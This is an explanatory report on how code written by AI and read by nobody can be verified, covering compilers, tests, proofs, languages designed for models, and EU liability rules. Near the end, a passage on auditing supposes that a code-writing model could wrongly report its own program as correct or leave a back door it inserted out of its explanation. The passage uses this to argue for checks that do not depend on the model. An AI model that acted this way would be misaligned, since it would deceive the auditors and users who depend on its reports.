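# Verifying machine-generated code not written for human readers

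## What code that nobody reads is, and how code is checked

Unread code is code that runs without any person having read it. Some has always existed, but until recently people wrote most software and knew roughly what was in it, and in many companies a colleague read each change before it went into use. AI models now write a large part of new software, faster than people can read it. Agents do much of this work. They are AI models that act in steps, using tools such as a terminal, until a task is done. An agent can also write a program once for a recurring task and then rerun it with few or no further calls to the model. Agents may pass such a program, called a routine, to one another without any person opening it.

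Verification means establishing, by reading, testing or proof, that code does what it should. For decades, programmers relied heavily on colleagues to read their code. Programmers, researchers and AI companies now disagree about what, if anything, should replace that review.

### Source code and machine code

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language such as C or Python. A processor cannot run that text. It runs machine code, a string of bytes in which each short group stands for one very simple operation. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. (Some languages, Python among them, usually rely on an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions itself.)

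A program that sorts a list of numbers spends much of its time comparing two of them to decide which comes first. In C, a function that returns the smaller of two whole numbers takes one line:

```c
int smaller(int a, int b) { return a < b ? a : b; }
```

The part after `return` means "give back a if a is less than b, and otherwise give back b". For the type of processor in most servers, a compiler can turn this line into eight bytes, which programmers usually write in base 16: `89 f0 39 f7 0f 4c c7 c3`. Assembly, a notation with one line for each machine instruction, shows the same eight bytes in a form that a trained person can follow.

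| Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `89 f0` | `mov eax, esi` | Copy b into the place for the result |
| `39 f7` | `cmp edi, esi` | Compare a with b |
| `0f 4c c7` | `cmovl eax, edi` | If a was less than b, put a there instead |
| `c3` | `ret` | Return to the part of the program that called the function |

A disassembler converts bytes back to assembly. It cannot restore the names `smaller`, `a` and `b`, or any comment on what the function was for, because the compiler discarded them. This loss hardly matters for eight bytes of code, but it matters a great deal for ten million, because a reader has to work out the purpose of every piece from its behaviour.

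### Three meanings of "code not written for readers"

People use phrases of this sort for three different things, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

The most common kind today is ordinary source code that nobody happens to read. An agent writes Python with sensible names and comments, the automatic checks pass, and the code goes into use. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that lets its model Claude write and run programs, is partly made this way. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts proposed changes by risk to determine whether each needs approval from zero, one or two people. The engineer who asked for a change may still have looked through it, and anyone can open the file later when something breaks.

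Machine-oriented code takes a form that suits models or processors, without regard to human readability. It may still be source code, in a notation designed for models. Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. A designer might therefore strip out long names, comments and layout, shrinking the function above to something like `f(a,b)=a<b?a:b`. Another designer might instead require declarations that people would find tedious to write but that help a checking tool. In both cases the code still goes through a compiler or interpreter, which can reject a program that breaks the rules of the language.

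A model could also write machine code directly, producing the eight bytes without any source code. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted in 2026 that this would happen by the end of the year. *Elon Musk* (Moadel, 2026) quotes him as saying "The AI just creates the binary directly" (a binary is a file of machine code). Skipping the source code removes the compiler's checks as well as the readable text. A C compiler flags a program that passes a customer's name to `smaller` where a number belongs, but a processor runs the bytes without checking for such mistakes.

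Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The New Compiler Stack*, surveyed 159 studies of language models in compiling, including several that use a model in place of the compiler, a problem they call "notoriously difficult". Using a model this way is similar to generating code that nobody reads, except that the source code still exists and people can compare the model's output against it.

### Specifications, reviews, tests and proofs

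A specification is a statement of what a program must do, separate from how it does it. For a function that takes a list *a* and returns a sorted list *b*, two conditions are enough:

- each item in *b* is less than or equal to the next one, or *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁;
- every value occurs in *b* exactly as often as in *a*.

Without the condition on counts, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification, since an empty list is never out of order. Most software has no specification this exact, only a paragraph of English or an idea in a customer's head.

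Suppose an agent writes the sorting function in Python as `sorted(set(items))`. The `set` step removes duplicates, so the list 2, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2. How would anyone find this mistake?

Review means judging code by reading it, whether the reader is a person or a model. A reviewer who knows Python will probably notice `set` and ask whether repeats matter. Reviews also serve purposes other than finding bugs. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Addy Osmani, an engineer who works on Claude Code, describes a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments. He reports that only 14% concerned defects, while the rest did such things as teach, share context and suggest better approaches. A substitute for review that only finds bugs would leave most of this work undone.

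A test runs the code on particular inputs and compares the results with what should come out. If the programmer tests the faulty function on 3, 1, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3 and passes, because the list has no repeats. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three types of test that go further:

- In a property test, the programmer writes down something that must hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of inputs in search of an exception. For the property "the output is as long as the input", a batch of random short lists would very soon include one with a repeat.
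- A differential test runs an old program and its replacement on the same inputs. The old sorting function keeps both 2s, the new one loses one, and the difference shows up.
- An end-to-end test works through the whole product as a user would: put two copies of a book in a shopping cart, sort the cart by price, and look whether both are still there.

Osmani would pick end-to-end tests if a team could have only one type, because a function can pass its own tests while the feature around it fails. But an end-to-end test with two different books in the cart would have missed this fault. Tests check only the inputs that a person or program tried. Ten 32-bit whole numbers can form 2³²⁰ different lists, about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which is more than any computer could ever test.

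A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification for every input, and a small program called the proof checker checks each step. No such proof exists for the faulty function, because its output for the list 2, 1, 2 violates the condition on counts. If the specification had included only the condition on order, however, a proof would have succeeded despite the fault.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. For a sorting function that has been proved correct, it includes the proof checker, the compiler that turned the source into machine code, and the processor. Tests also have a trusted base, because a wrong expected answer or a bug in the testing tool can let a faulty program pass.

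A sandbox offers a different kind of protection by limiting what a program can reach, whatever code it contains. It can keep the sorting function from deleting files or contacting a stranger's server, but it won't prevent errors such as the loss of the customer's second book.

### Why people run compiler output unread

Hardly anyone reads the machine code that compilers produce, and people often cite this as a precedent when they predict that AI-written code will go unread too. The precedent holds only to the extent that the reasons for trusting compilers also apply to AI systems that write code.

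A given version of a compiler doesn't change, and the same source with the same settings produces the same machine code, apart from trivial differences such as embedded dates. Millions of people run their own programs through it, so faults have a fair chance of being found, and one fix then works for everyone. Compilers do have bugs, but a programmer whose code misbehaves is nearly always right to suspect the code first. A less often mentioned reason to trust compilers is that source code has an exact meaning. The definition of C settles what `smaller(3, 5)` must return, so if the machine code returns 5, the translation is wrong.

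That exactness makes it possible to prove a compiler correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues, mostly at the French research institute Inria, did so with CompCert, a compiler for C. Their machine-checked proof shows that if CompCert accepts a C program whose meaning is well defined, the assembly code it produces behaves only in ways that the C program allows. The proof covers all such programs, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each one. This removes most of the compiler from the trusted base, which still includes the proof checker, the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, and some parts that the proof doesn't cover. The proof is only about translation, so if a C function wrongly drops repeated values, the assembly code CompCert produces will drop them too.

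A language model lacks several of these qualities. Osmani argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* that nobody can certify a model the way engineers certified older code generators, because it does not reliably give the same answer twice. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same request for a sorting function may produce a correct one on Monday and the version with `set` on Tuesday. Providers also replace their models every few months.

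Variation is the easier part of the problem. A company can freeze one version of a model and switch off most of the randomness, and would then get the same program from the same request. That program would repeat the same mistake, however, and a small change in wording could still produce a quite different program. The lack of an exact source is harder to fix. "Sort the customers by name" doesn't specify how to handle capital letters, accents or two customers called Maria Silva. No definition of English settles such points, so nobody can state a correctness theorem like CompCert's for an English request without first turning the request into a formal specification.

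The experience of millions of users counts for less with a model than with a compiler. It gives an idea of how often the model goes wrong on a type of task, but no earlier user has run the particular program the model has just written.

When a model generates code, each program it produces has to be checked. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a workflow needs a step to validate code that a model rewrites, whereas a traditional deterministic compiler does not need one. They also describe using the model as a "selector" that only picks from a list of transformations the compiler already offers, such as the order in which to apply its optimizations. The compiler then carries out the transformations, so a bad choice makes the program slower but does not change its meaning. However, the model cannot discover an improvement that is missing from the list.

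Checks on a finished program don't depend on who or what wrote it. A sorting function with a machine-checked proof is equally trustworthy whether a model or a professor wrote it, given the same specification and the same trusted base.

### How much code AI systems write

The companies that build the models publish the highest figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines that went into production, and it is probably an underestimate, because the tracking has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code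 by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it, according to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026).

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimates that if each line is as good as before, the eightfold rise means a researcher gets at least twice as much done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

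The number of changes merged at Anthropic rose again over the summer, from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure looks closer to a record than an average. The company's chart, which Willison (2026) reproduced under the same title, shows about 17,000 a day early that month and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September.

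Data from outside the AI companies is less complete, and nobody has measured AI's share of code across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed. GitHub's own data shows that more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a shared body of code) in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

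None of these figures measures unread code. Google's 75% is code that engineers approved, and approval can mean anything from a careful reading to a glance. Osmani doubts that careful reading has kept up at Anthropic, writing in *The Code Nobody Reads* that "nobody reads eight times as much code carefully". Many firms in the wider economy still try to read their code carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. After agents arrived, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The amount of finished software did not increase in proportion to the extra code.

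## The case for code written by machines for machines

Supporters of machine-oriented code believe that programming languages look the way they do because people had to type and read them. Their argument has three steps:

1. Human limits shaped today's programming languages.
2. If models write and edit the code, readability still costs something, but nobody needs it.
3. Designers should therefore choose whatever form runs fastest, uses the fewest tokens or is easiest to check.

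The manifesto for ilo, a language Daniel John Morris created for agents, begins with the claim that "Every programming language in use today was designed for people". Many software conventions were too. For example, people can hold only about seven items in working memory, so programmers divide their work into small files. In one common way of building web services in Java, the code that answers a single type of request fills eight or more files. Ustynov (2026) estimates in *Beyond Human-Readable* that only about 18 of the code's 170 lines actually handle the request. An agent gains little from the division, and it uses tokens on every file it opens.

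The limits of human typists had the opposite effect. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, points out in *A Language For Agents* (2026) that language designers treated typing as laborious and gave up some clarity for brevity. He explains that many languages let programmers leave out a value's type, such as number or text, which makes it harder for both people and agents to tell what the value is. A language for models might therefore be more explicit than Python in some places and terser in others.

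Mark Seemann, a critic of the idea, sums up the second step in ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026). He notes that even assembly was made for people and asks, if nobody has to look at the code, "why not generate machine code?" Mark Edmondson, who created the language AILANG, thinks languages for AI are inevitable. He argues in *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans* (2026) that if AI does all coding from now on, and does it better in some languages than in others, people will come to prefer a language made for it. AI does not yet do all coding. When Edmondson asked a conference audience in Copenhagen who had AI do 90% of their coding, almost every hand went up, but only about a tenth stayed up for 100%.

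The three aims in the last step can conflict. Machine code is the natural choice for speed, but it gives a checking tool little information. Declarations make checking easier but use more tokens. Morris tries to settle such conflicts with a single measure, the total number of tokens from the request to working code. This includes the tokens an agent spends on reading the language's manual, on error messages and on second attempts, so a declaration can save more tokens than it uses if it prevents a failed attempt. A very short program can also increase the total, because a model may need extra tokens to work out what it means, as happened when Ustynov abbreviated log files.

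### Musk's forecast

Elon Musk made his forecast about binaries in February 2026, at a staff meeting of his AI company xAI. Babu and Hu reported for Reuters on 11 February that he expected the change "maybe even by the end of this year". According to the transcript of the recording in CEO Interviews' *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), he also said AI could make "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler" and called traditional coding "an intermediate step that actually will not be needed".

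There is a reasonable argument for the claim about efficiency. A compiler has to preserve what the source code does, whether or not the user needs all of it. If a shop's program sorts 100,000 products by price and then shows the ten cheapest, a compiler will generally keep the full sort. A model given the page's purpose can replace the sort with a search for the ten cheapest products, which takes much less work. But the model could make the same change in C and let a compiler translate it. Writing the binary directly helps only if the model also finds better instructions than the compiler for the same method.

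Glauber Costa, founder of the database company Turso, doubts that Musk's approach of having models write binaries directly would be worthwhile even if models could do it. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (engrlog, 2026) quotes his argument that compiling is a solved problem and that processor time is cheaper than tokens. Costa adds that if AI became better at compiling than existing compilers, it would write a new compiler and use that from then on. This seems right for improvements that apply to many programs. An improvement that works for only one program would still favour Musk's approach, though someone would have to pay for a model to find it each time.

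Kai Lin Woon, an associate professor at the University of Malaya, said in Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* (2026) that AI might eventually create machine-level instructions more directly, but he was not convinced that programming languages would become obsolete by the end of 2026. That date does look wrong, since agents at Anthropic and on GitHub were still producing source code in September, and more of it than ever.

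### Languages designed for models

Several programmers have kept source code and redesigned the language. The announcement of one catalogue, which PulseAugur quotes, counts 21 languages for AI agents that have appeared since late 2025. The designers disagree about what models need. Ted Neward's research site describes one group that simplifies the notation so that models make fewer mistakes, and another that expects mistakes and relies on the compiler to catch them. (A further group thinks the problem lies in how agents coordinate, and not in the language at all.)

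Morris wants both a terse notation and a compiler that catches mistakes. The documentation for ilo (2026) compares a short function in Python, which adds tax to the price of an order, with the same function in ilo (shown here with one name changed):

```python
def total(price, quantity, rate):
    sub = price * quantity
    tax = sub * rate
    return sub + tax
```

```text
tot p:n q:n r:n>n;a=*p q;t=*a r;+a t
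```

The ilo line defines a function `tot` with three inputs, `p`, `q` and `r`. The `n` after each colon marks the input as a number, and `>n` marks the result as one too. `a=*p q` multiplies price by quantity, `t=*a r` calculates the tax, and `+a t` adds the two. Because each operator comes before the values it applies to, ilo needs no parentheses to group operations.

The ilo version has 36 characters, about a third as many as the Python. Most of the difference comes from short names and missing line breaks, which Python also allows. Written that way, the Python has 37 characters: `def tot(p,q,r):a=p*q;t=a*r;return a+t`. The ilo version also includes types, which ilo checks before the program runs, as a C compiler does. Python would raise an error for a wrong type only when it reached the multiplication, if at all.

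NERD, another language in Neward's survey, uses words in place of operator symbols, whereas Morris replaced most of ilo's control-flow words with symbols. Both choices can be defended, because a common English word is usually one token, as are many symbols. Morris found that abbreviating `user` to `uid` saves characters but no tokens. Although ilo puts saving tokens ahead of readability, he kept some long names for its built-in functions, such as `default-on-err`, because agents confused the shorter alternatives with other names.

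NanoLang, released in January 2026 by Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, requires a test for every function. A test for the tax function might check that two items at 10 each, with a rate of 0.1, come to 22. Like ilo, NanoLang puts operators first, but it keeps the parentheses, so `(+ a (* b c))` has only one reading. NanoLang translates the program into C for an ordinary compiler. Hubbard intends the language to be readable by people too, so it departs less radically from conventional languages than ilo does.

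Edmondson removed loops from AILANG, along with variables whose value changes as the program runs. To add up a list, a function takes the first item and calls itself on the rest, with a separate line for the empty list. He says he did this at the AI's request, because every case is then visible in one place. Each function must also declare what it can access outside the program. If the declaration lists only printing and files, the compiler rejects a function that uses the network.

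AILANG programs can also include conditions that Z3, an automatic solver, tries to prove. In Edmondson's example, a function subtracts a discount from a price, and the condition is that the result is never negative if both inputs are zero or more. Z3 finds a counterexample, a price of 0 and a discount of 1, which the agent can use to repair the function. However, someone has to write the condition first, and a solver can't prove or disprove every condition.

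Zero, which the web company Vercel introduced in May 2026, departs furthest from ordinary source code. According to InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026), the compiler has read its input from a binary file since version 0.3.0. The file stores the program as a graph, a network of linked parts. Agents query the graph and submit changes, which the tools reject if they are based on an outdated version. People can still export text from the graph to review a program. Zero's error messages include fixed codes and suggested repairs in a form that software can parse.

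Some designers ask a model what kind of language suits it. AkitaOnRails' *AI Agents* (2026) describes asking Claude and OpenAI's Codex to list the features of a language that ignored human comfort. Ronacher distrusts such answers because agents "will lie to you" and reflect the code they have seen. He prefers to count how many edits and attempts an agent needs for common tasks. AILANG's omission of loops is a plausible idea that still needs its own test of this kind.

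Few people seem to use these languages. The usual public measure is GitHub stars, which are bookmarks and show curiosity more than use. AILANG had 26 stars in mid-June 2026, after 110 releases, according to Ted Neward's research site. Edmondson's clients do, however, run an AILANG program that extracts text from office documents. SourcePulse's *nanolang* lists 586 stars for NanoLang. Zero has more than 5,200, but its developers warn users to keep it away from production systems. Morris also labels ilo experimental.

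### Models have seen little code in new languages

A model learns Python from an enormous amount of existing code, and no such collection exists for a new language. One commenter quoted by InfoQ predicts that agents will be best at the languages that "show up the most in the pretrain", the text a model first learns from. Edmondson reports supporting evidence from LoCoBench, a set of programming tasks on which models did better in Python and JavaScript than in C++ and Rust. He thinks the amount of training data is a likely reason. If this objection holds, his argument that languages for AI are inevitable fails, because AI would code best in an old language.

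Ronacher agrees that an agent does dramatically better in a language it has learned in training, but he now thinks new languages can succeed anyway, for several reasons. Good tools matter as well as familiarity. Agents can work in Zig, a little-used language that changes often, if someone points them to the right manual, yet they struggle with Apple's widely used Swift because its tools are awkward. A new language can also borrow familiar notation. And it no longer needs a large stock of ready-made components, because an agent can translate one from another language. Ronacher had an agent rewrite a network driver in JavaScript because this was easier than connecting his project to the existing versions in Rust, C or Go.

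Models can also learn a language from its manual as they work. In November 2025, the developer Simon Willison argued that most languages resemble older ones so closely that the essentials fit in a few thousand tokens. He expected models to do very well with such a document, especially if they could run a compiler and respond to its messages (Willison, 2025). Willison (2026) tested this two months later in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a guide to NanoLang and asking for a program that draws a fractal. The first attempt did not compile, so he gave it to Claude Code with a copy of the NanoLang project. The agent read the examples, followed the compiler's messages and produced a working version. This is only one program, but it suggests that a compiler and some examples can make up for a good deal of missing training.

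Edmondson has tested more programs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same tasks in both languages, the first version of AILANG trailed Python by 66.7 percentage points. After many revisions to the language and its instructions, AILANG led by 4.5 points. The recovery is impressive for a language the model had not been trained on, but the lead is much less meaningful because Edmondson chose the tasks himself and revised AILANG in response to the results. The set also had only 33 tasks in June 2026, so 4.5 points amounts to one or two tasks. Weaker models that could solve the problems in Python often failed to produce working AILANG, which suggests that unfamiliar languages should become less of an obstacle as models improve.

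The objection still has some force because reading the manual uses tokens. If a manual took 3,000 tokens and the language saved 20 tokens per function, an agent would have to write 150 functions to offset one reading. Morris includes the manual's tokens in his total and expects them to disappear once developers train models on ilo, but developers have little reason to do that while hardly anyone uses the language.

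### Tegmark's conjecture

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has a different reason for wanting machines to write code. He thinks the code could replace the models themselves. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody knows how to check. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), he proposed using powerful networks to discover knowledge and algorithms and write them out as ordinary programs, then running only the programs. The network would also supply a machine-checked proof that each program meets a specification written by people, so nobody would have to read the program or the proof.

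The plan works only if a neural network can express its knowledge as code. Tegmark observes that cats can't do this, while people can write down a modest part of what they know in Python and share it. He conjectures that "the extractable fraction of the knowledge of a neural network grows with intelligence". If he is right, people would have the least need to run the most capable systems, which are also the most dangerous to run directly. Tegmark compares this to a scientist who invents a better way to fly a rocket to a space station. Nobody would have the scientist steer the rocket, because a program could do it.

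Tegmark uses the comparison with cats and people as an illustration and doesn't measure the fraction in his talk. The conjecture is most plausible for knowledge that amounts to a method. A network that discovered a better way to schedule trains could probably write it out, and people could specify that no two trains may occupy the same stretch of track. It is harder to see how a network would export the ability to tell from a photograph that someone is worried. Nobody can specify that exactly, and a program that did it well might be little more than a copy of the network. More capable models will presumably gain abilities of both kinds, so the amount they can export could grow while the fraction shrinks. Either way, the exports would include useful programs, but for tasks that depend on abilities the network can't export, people would still have to run the network itself or do without.

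## The case for keeping code readable

In Tegmark's plan, proofs would make reading programs unnecessary. Some programmers think people should stay able to read code and should read it when the software matters. Some of their objections apply only to binaries that have no source code, while others apply to any code that no person has read.

### What programming languages provide besides readable text

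In his essay on the ploeh blog, Seemann argues that people who want models to write machine code have overlooked the benefits of high-level languages other than readability. One such benefit is portability. The eight bytes for `smaller` are useless on a phone with an ARM processor, which has different instructions, but a compiler can produce a version for each processor from the same line of C. A model could write the two binaries separately, but its answers vary, so the programs might behave differently in some rare case, and someone would have to check both.

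Languages also allow automatic checks. A strict type system rules out categories of mistakes, such as using a value that is missing. In some languages, a programmer can list the three ways a customer may pay, and the compiler will reject any function that deals with only two of them. Seemann would not trust an important system that a model had written in C, let alone in machine code, because C makes it easy to misuse memory in ways that attackers exploit. Testing might persuade him that such a system works, but he thinks it is much harder to establish that a black box is secure.

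A third benefit is the repeatable build. Once engineers have removed trivial differences such as embedded dates, anyone with the source can rebuild the program and compare the result with the copy a company distributes. If the two match, the distributed copy was built from the source they have read.

The engrlog article also describes what programmers would lose in everyday work. They compare two versions of a source file line by line to see what changed, and when a program crashes, they can usually trace the fault to a line of source. With only a binary, they get a memory address. Security researchers do compare binaries to find out what a software update fixed, so the article goes too far in claiming that nobody can do this meaningfully. But it takes skill and time, whereas comparing source files takes seconds.

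These are strong reasons to keep source code, but they hold even if no one reads it. A compiler checks types whether or not a person opens the file. The designer of AILANG could accept nearly all of this, and Seemann himself thinks a new language made for models would make sense, provided it had as many built-in checks as possible.

### Needs that nobody wrote down

Automatic checks compare a program with something a person or model has stated: a type, an expected result or a specification. They can't find a need that nobody stated. In test-driven development, programmers write each test before the code it checks. The most common mistake, according to Seemann (2026) in *Releasing AI-generated software*, is failing to think of a test, and the programmer may never notice the gap. A reader who knows what the software is for might notice it, as with the `set` step that would lose a customer's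 second book.

The best-known evidence on what readers find is the 2013 Microsoft study that Osmani cites. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and took 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Finding defects was the main reason 44% of the programmers reviewed code. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those dealt with simple slips in logic, such as an overlooked special case. Only five were about security. The largest category, at 29%, was improvements that didn't affect correctness, such as removing unused code, followed by questions and answers about what a change was for. Bacchelli and Bird warned that relying on review to ensure quality "may be fraught".

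Both sides can use this result. Opponents of human review, such as the software researcher Martin Monperrus, can point out that the reviewers discussed few defects and that most of those were shallow. Osmani concludes instead that if review was never mostly about bugs, "the machines will review it" is a weaker answer than it sounds.

The 14% is a share of comments, not of defects, so it doesn't show what fraction of the defects reviewers caught. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which left out comments that nobody answered. People wrote all the code in the study. When an agent writes the code, no colleague learns from the reviewer's comments, so review loses part of its benefit. But the reviewer's own understanding of the change becomes more important. In 2013 the author of a change usually understood it even if the reviewer didn't, but with an agent's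 change, the reviewer may be the only person who does.

The survey answers about understanding are more useful here than the 14% figure. In the survey, 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which the programmers described as deeper and more likely to reveal subtle defects. Reading therefore seems to work best when the reader already knows the code, and fewer people will know it well as agents write more of it.

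### Why plausible code is hard to review

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026), a professor of software engineering, says he thinks AI makes the reviewer's job harder still. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand will probably fail unless they understand it first. An agent removes this safeguard. Its change arrives finished and has already passed the automatic tests, so a reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it.

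People are poor judges of their own understanding. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth" in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. He also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little. Faults in machine-generated code may also be harder to see. A tired programmer's slip often looks odd to a colleague who thinks about the problem differently, whereas a model produces code that looks right even when it is wrong.

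The research on explanations was about machines, and Spinellis says only that it could well apply to code. If it does, it weakens the case for reading code as much as it supports it. Spinellis concludes that reviewers should be more vigilant, but a company could just as reasonably conclude that reviewing AI-written code gives false confidence, and spend the money on better tests. It would be odd to expect more vigilance from people who face several times as much code as before. A more realistic policy is to read less code but read it properly, starting with the parts where missing an unstated need could do the most harm, such as payments or access to medical records. Osmani describes something similar at Anthropic, where the person who approves a change decides how closely it needs reading.

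Seemann has moved some way towards the other side. In March 2026 he ruled out unsupervised agents for anything important. By October he accepted that reading had never been foolproof, and that a process without human readers only has to beat the process with them. He doesn't claim that any process has done so yet, but he sees "no inherent barrier" to it. His remaining worry is who takes the blame.

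### A person has to answer for the software

In his October essay *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, Seemann (2026) argues that liability would fall on the engineer who approved the release. A court can't punish a model, the company that made the model will probably say it never intended unsupervised use, and a manager without technical training can claim to have relied on the engineers. Seemann imagines a judge telling the engineer, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." Even if AI-written software had fewer defects than any software people had ever written, some would remain, and a few might kill someone.

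Seemann cites James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. Liang had pleaded guilty to conspiracy for his part in software that cheated emissions tests, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to an engineer who unknowingly releases a bug. That engineer is more likely to lose a job or pay damages.

Making people responsible for something also doesn't guarantee that they will inspect it. Seemann mentions that Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible. Drivers are supposed to watch the road, but he expects people to take the risk of not watching, and to take the same risk with code they haven't read. His argument therefore gives more reason to think that engineers should be able to inspect what they approve than to think that they will.

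### What the law requires

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes companies liable for defective software but doesn't require anyone to read the code. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A company that sells an app under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if an agent wrote every line. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so a company that read all its code carefully is as liable for a dangerous defect as one that read none.

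Readability matters more once a case reaches court. Suppose an app miscalculates a patient's insulin dose and she is injured. The directive works as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The company must then disclose the relevant evidence it holds. A court can order it to present this in an easily understandable form, if the effort is proportionate.
3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.
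4. If it does, but the case is so complex that proving a defect is excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely.
5. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

A company that can't explain its own code would find the last step difficult. The directive doesn't rule out offering test records or a machine-checked proof instead of readable code. But the company can't excuse itself by saying that nobody had read the program, because the defence that a defect was undiscoverable depends on the most advanced knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company knew.

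Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A shop that lost sales because of a sorting error would have to rely on its contract or some other law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business.

The rules are due to apply to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). They depend on national laws, however, and some countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm counted only three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to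 parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A full notification must follow within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. A company can give the early warning without understanding its code, but a person or an agent has to work out what the code does before fixing the weakness. The act also requires technical documentation, including a description of the product's design and development, as listed in the European Union's *Annex VII Content of the Technical Documentation* (2024).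 Under the original timetable, this duty starts in December 2027. An agent could write the description, but someone would still have to check that it was true.

Aviation rules go further by connecting the source code to the machine code. DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and its Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers must measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised, using either the source code or the machine code. According to a passage quoted by Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, if a compiler adds Level A code that is "not directly traceable" to the source, engineers must verify those additions separately. LDRA's *Object code verification* gives the example of a compiler-inserted check that a program doesn't read past the end of a list.

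Programmers usually trust compiler output without reading it. The most safety-critical software is an exception, because compiled code that doesn't trace to source code needs extra verification. If a model wrote a flight-control binary directly, none of it would trace to source code, so by the same logic the whole program would need extra verification.

### Checks by someone who doesn't depend on the model

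Security analysts routinely examine malicious programs without their source code, and they can also test a binary by feeding it unusual inputs. The engrlog article's further claim that "You cannot audit what you cannot read" is therefore too strong. But auditing unreadable code is slow, specialised work, and few customers could pay for it for every program they use.

A better version of the objection is that unreadable code can leave an auditor dependent on the model that wrote it. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a model misreads this as more than 50 and writes the program accordingly. If the auditor can only practically understand the program by asking the same model, the model may repeat its misreading and report that the program is correct. A model that had inserted a back door could also leave it out of its explanation. With readable source code,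 the auditor can consult a colleague or a model from another company. The auditor doesn't have to be a person, but the check has to rest on something other than the explanation from the model that wrote the code.

### Restoring readable code on demand

Supporters of machine-oriented code answer much of this case by arguing that there is little reason to keep readable code all the time if it can be produced whenever someone wants it. A decompiler can turn machine code back into something like C, and a model can then add sensible names and comments.

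The delivery rule shows what can go wrong. In C, the correct function is:

```c
int free_delivery(int total) { return total >= 50; }
```

A compiler can turn this into nine bytes, and the faulty version, with `> 50`, into nine bytes that differ in only one place:

| Version | Bytes | Order of exactly 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `31 c0 83 ff 31 0f 9f c0 c3` | Free delivery |
| Faulty | `31 c0 83 ff 32 0f 9f c0 c3` | Customer pays |

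(The fifth byte is the number that the processor compares with the total. For whole numbers, "50 or more" is the same as "more than 49", so the correct version contains 49, which is `31` in base 16.)

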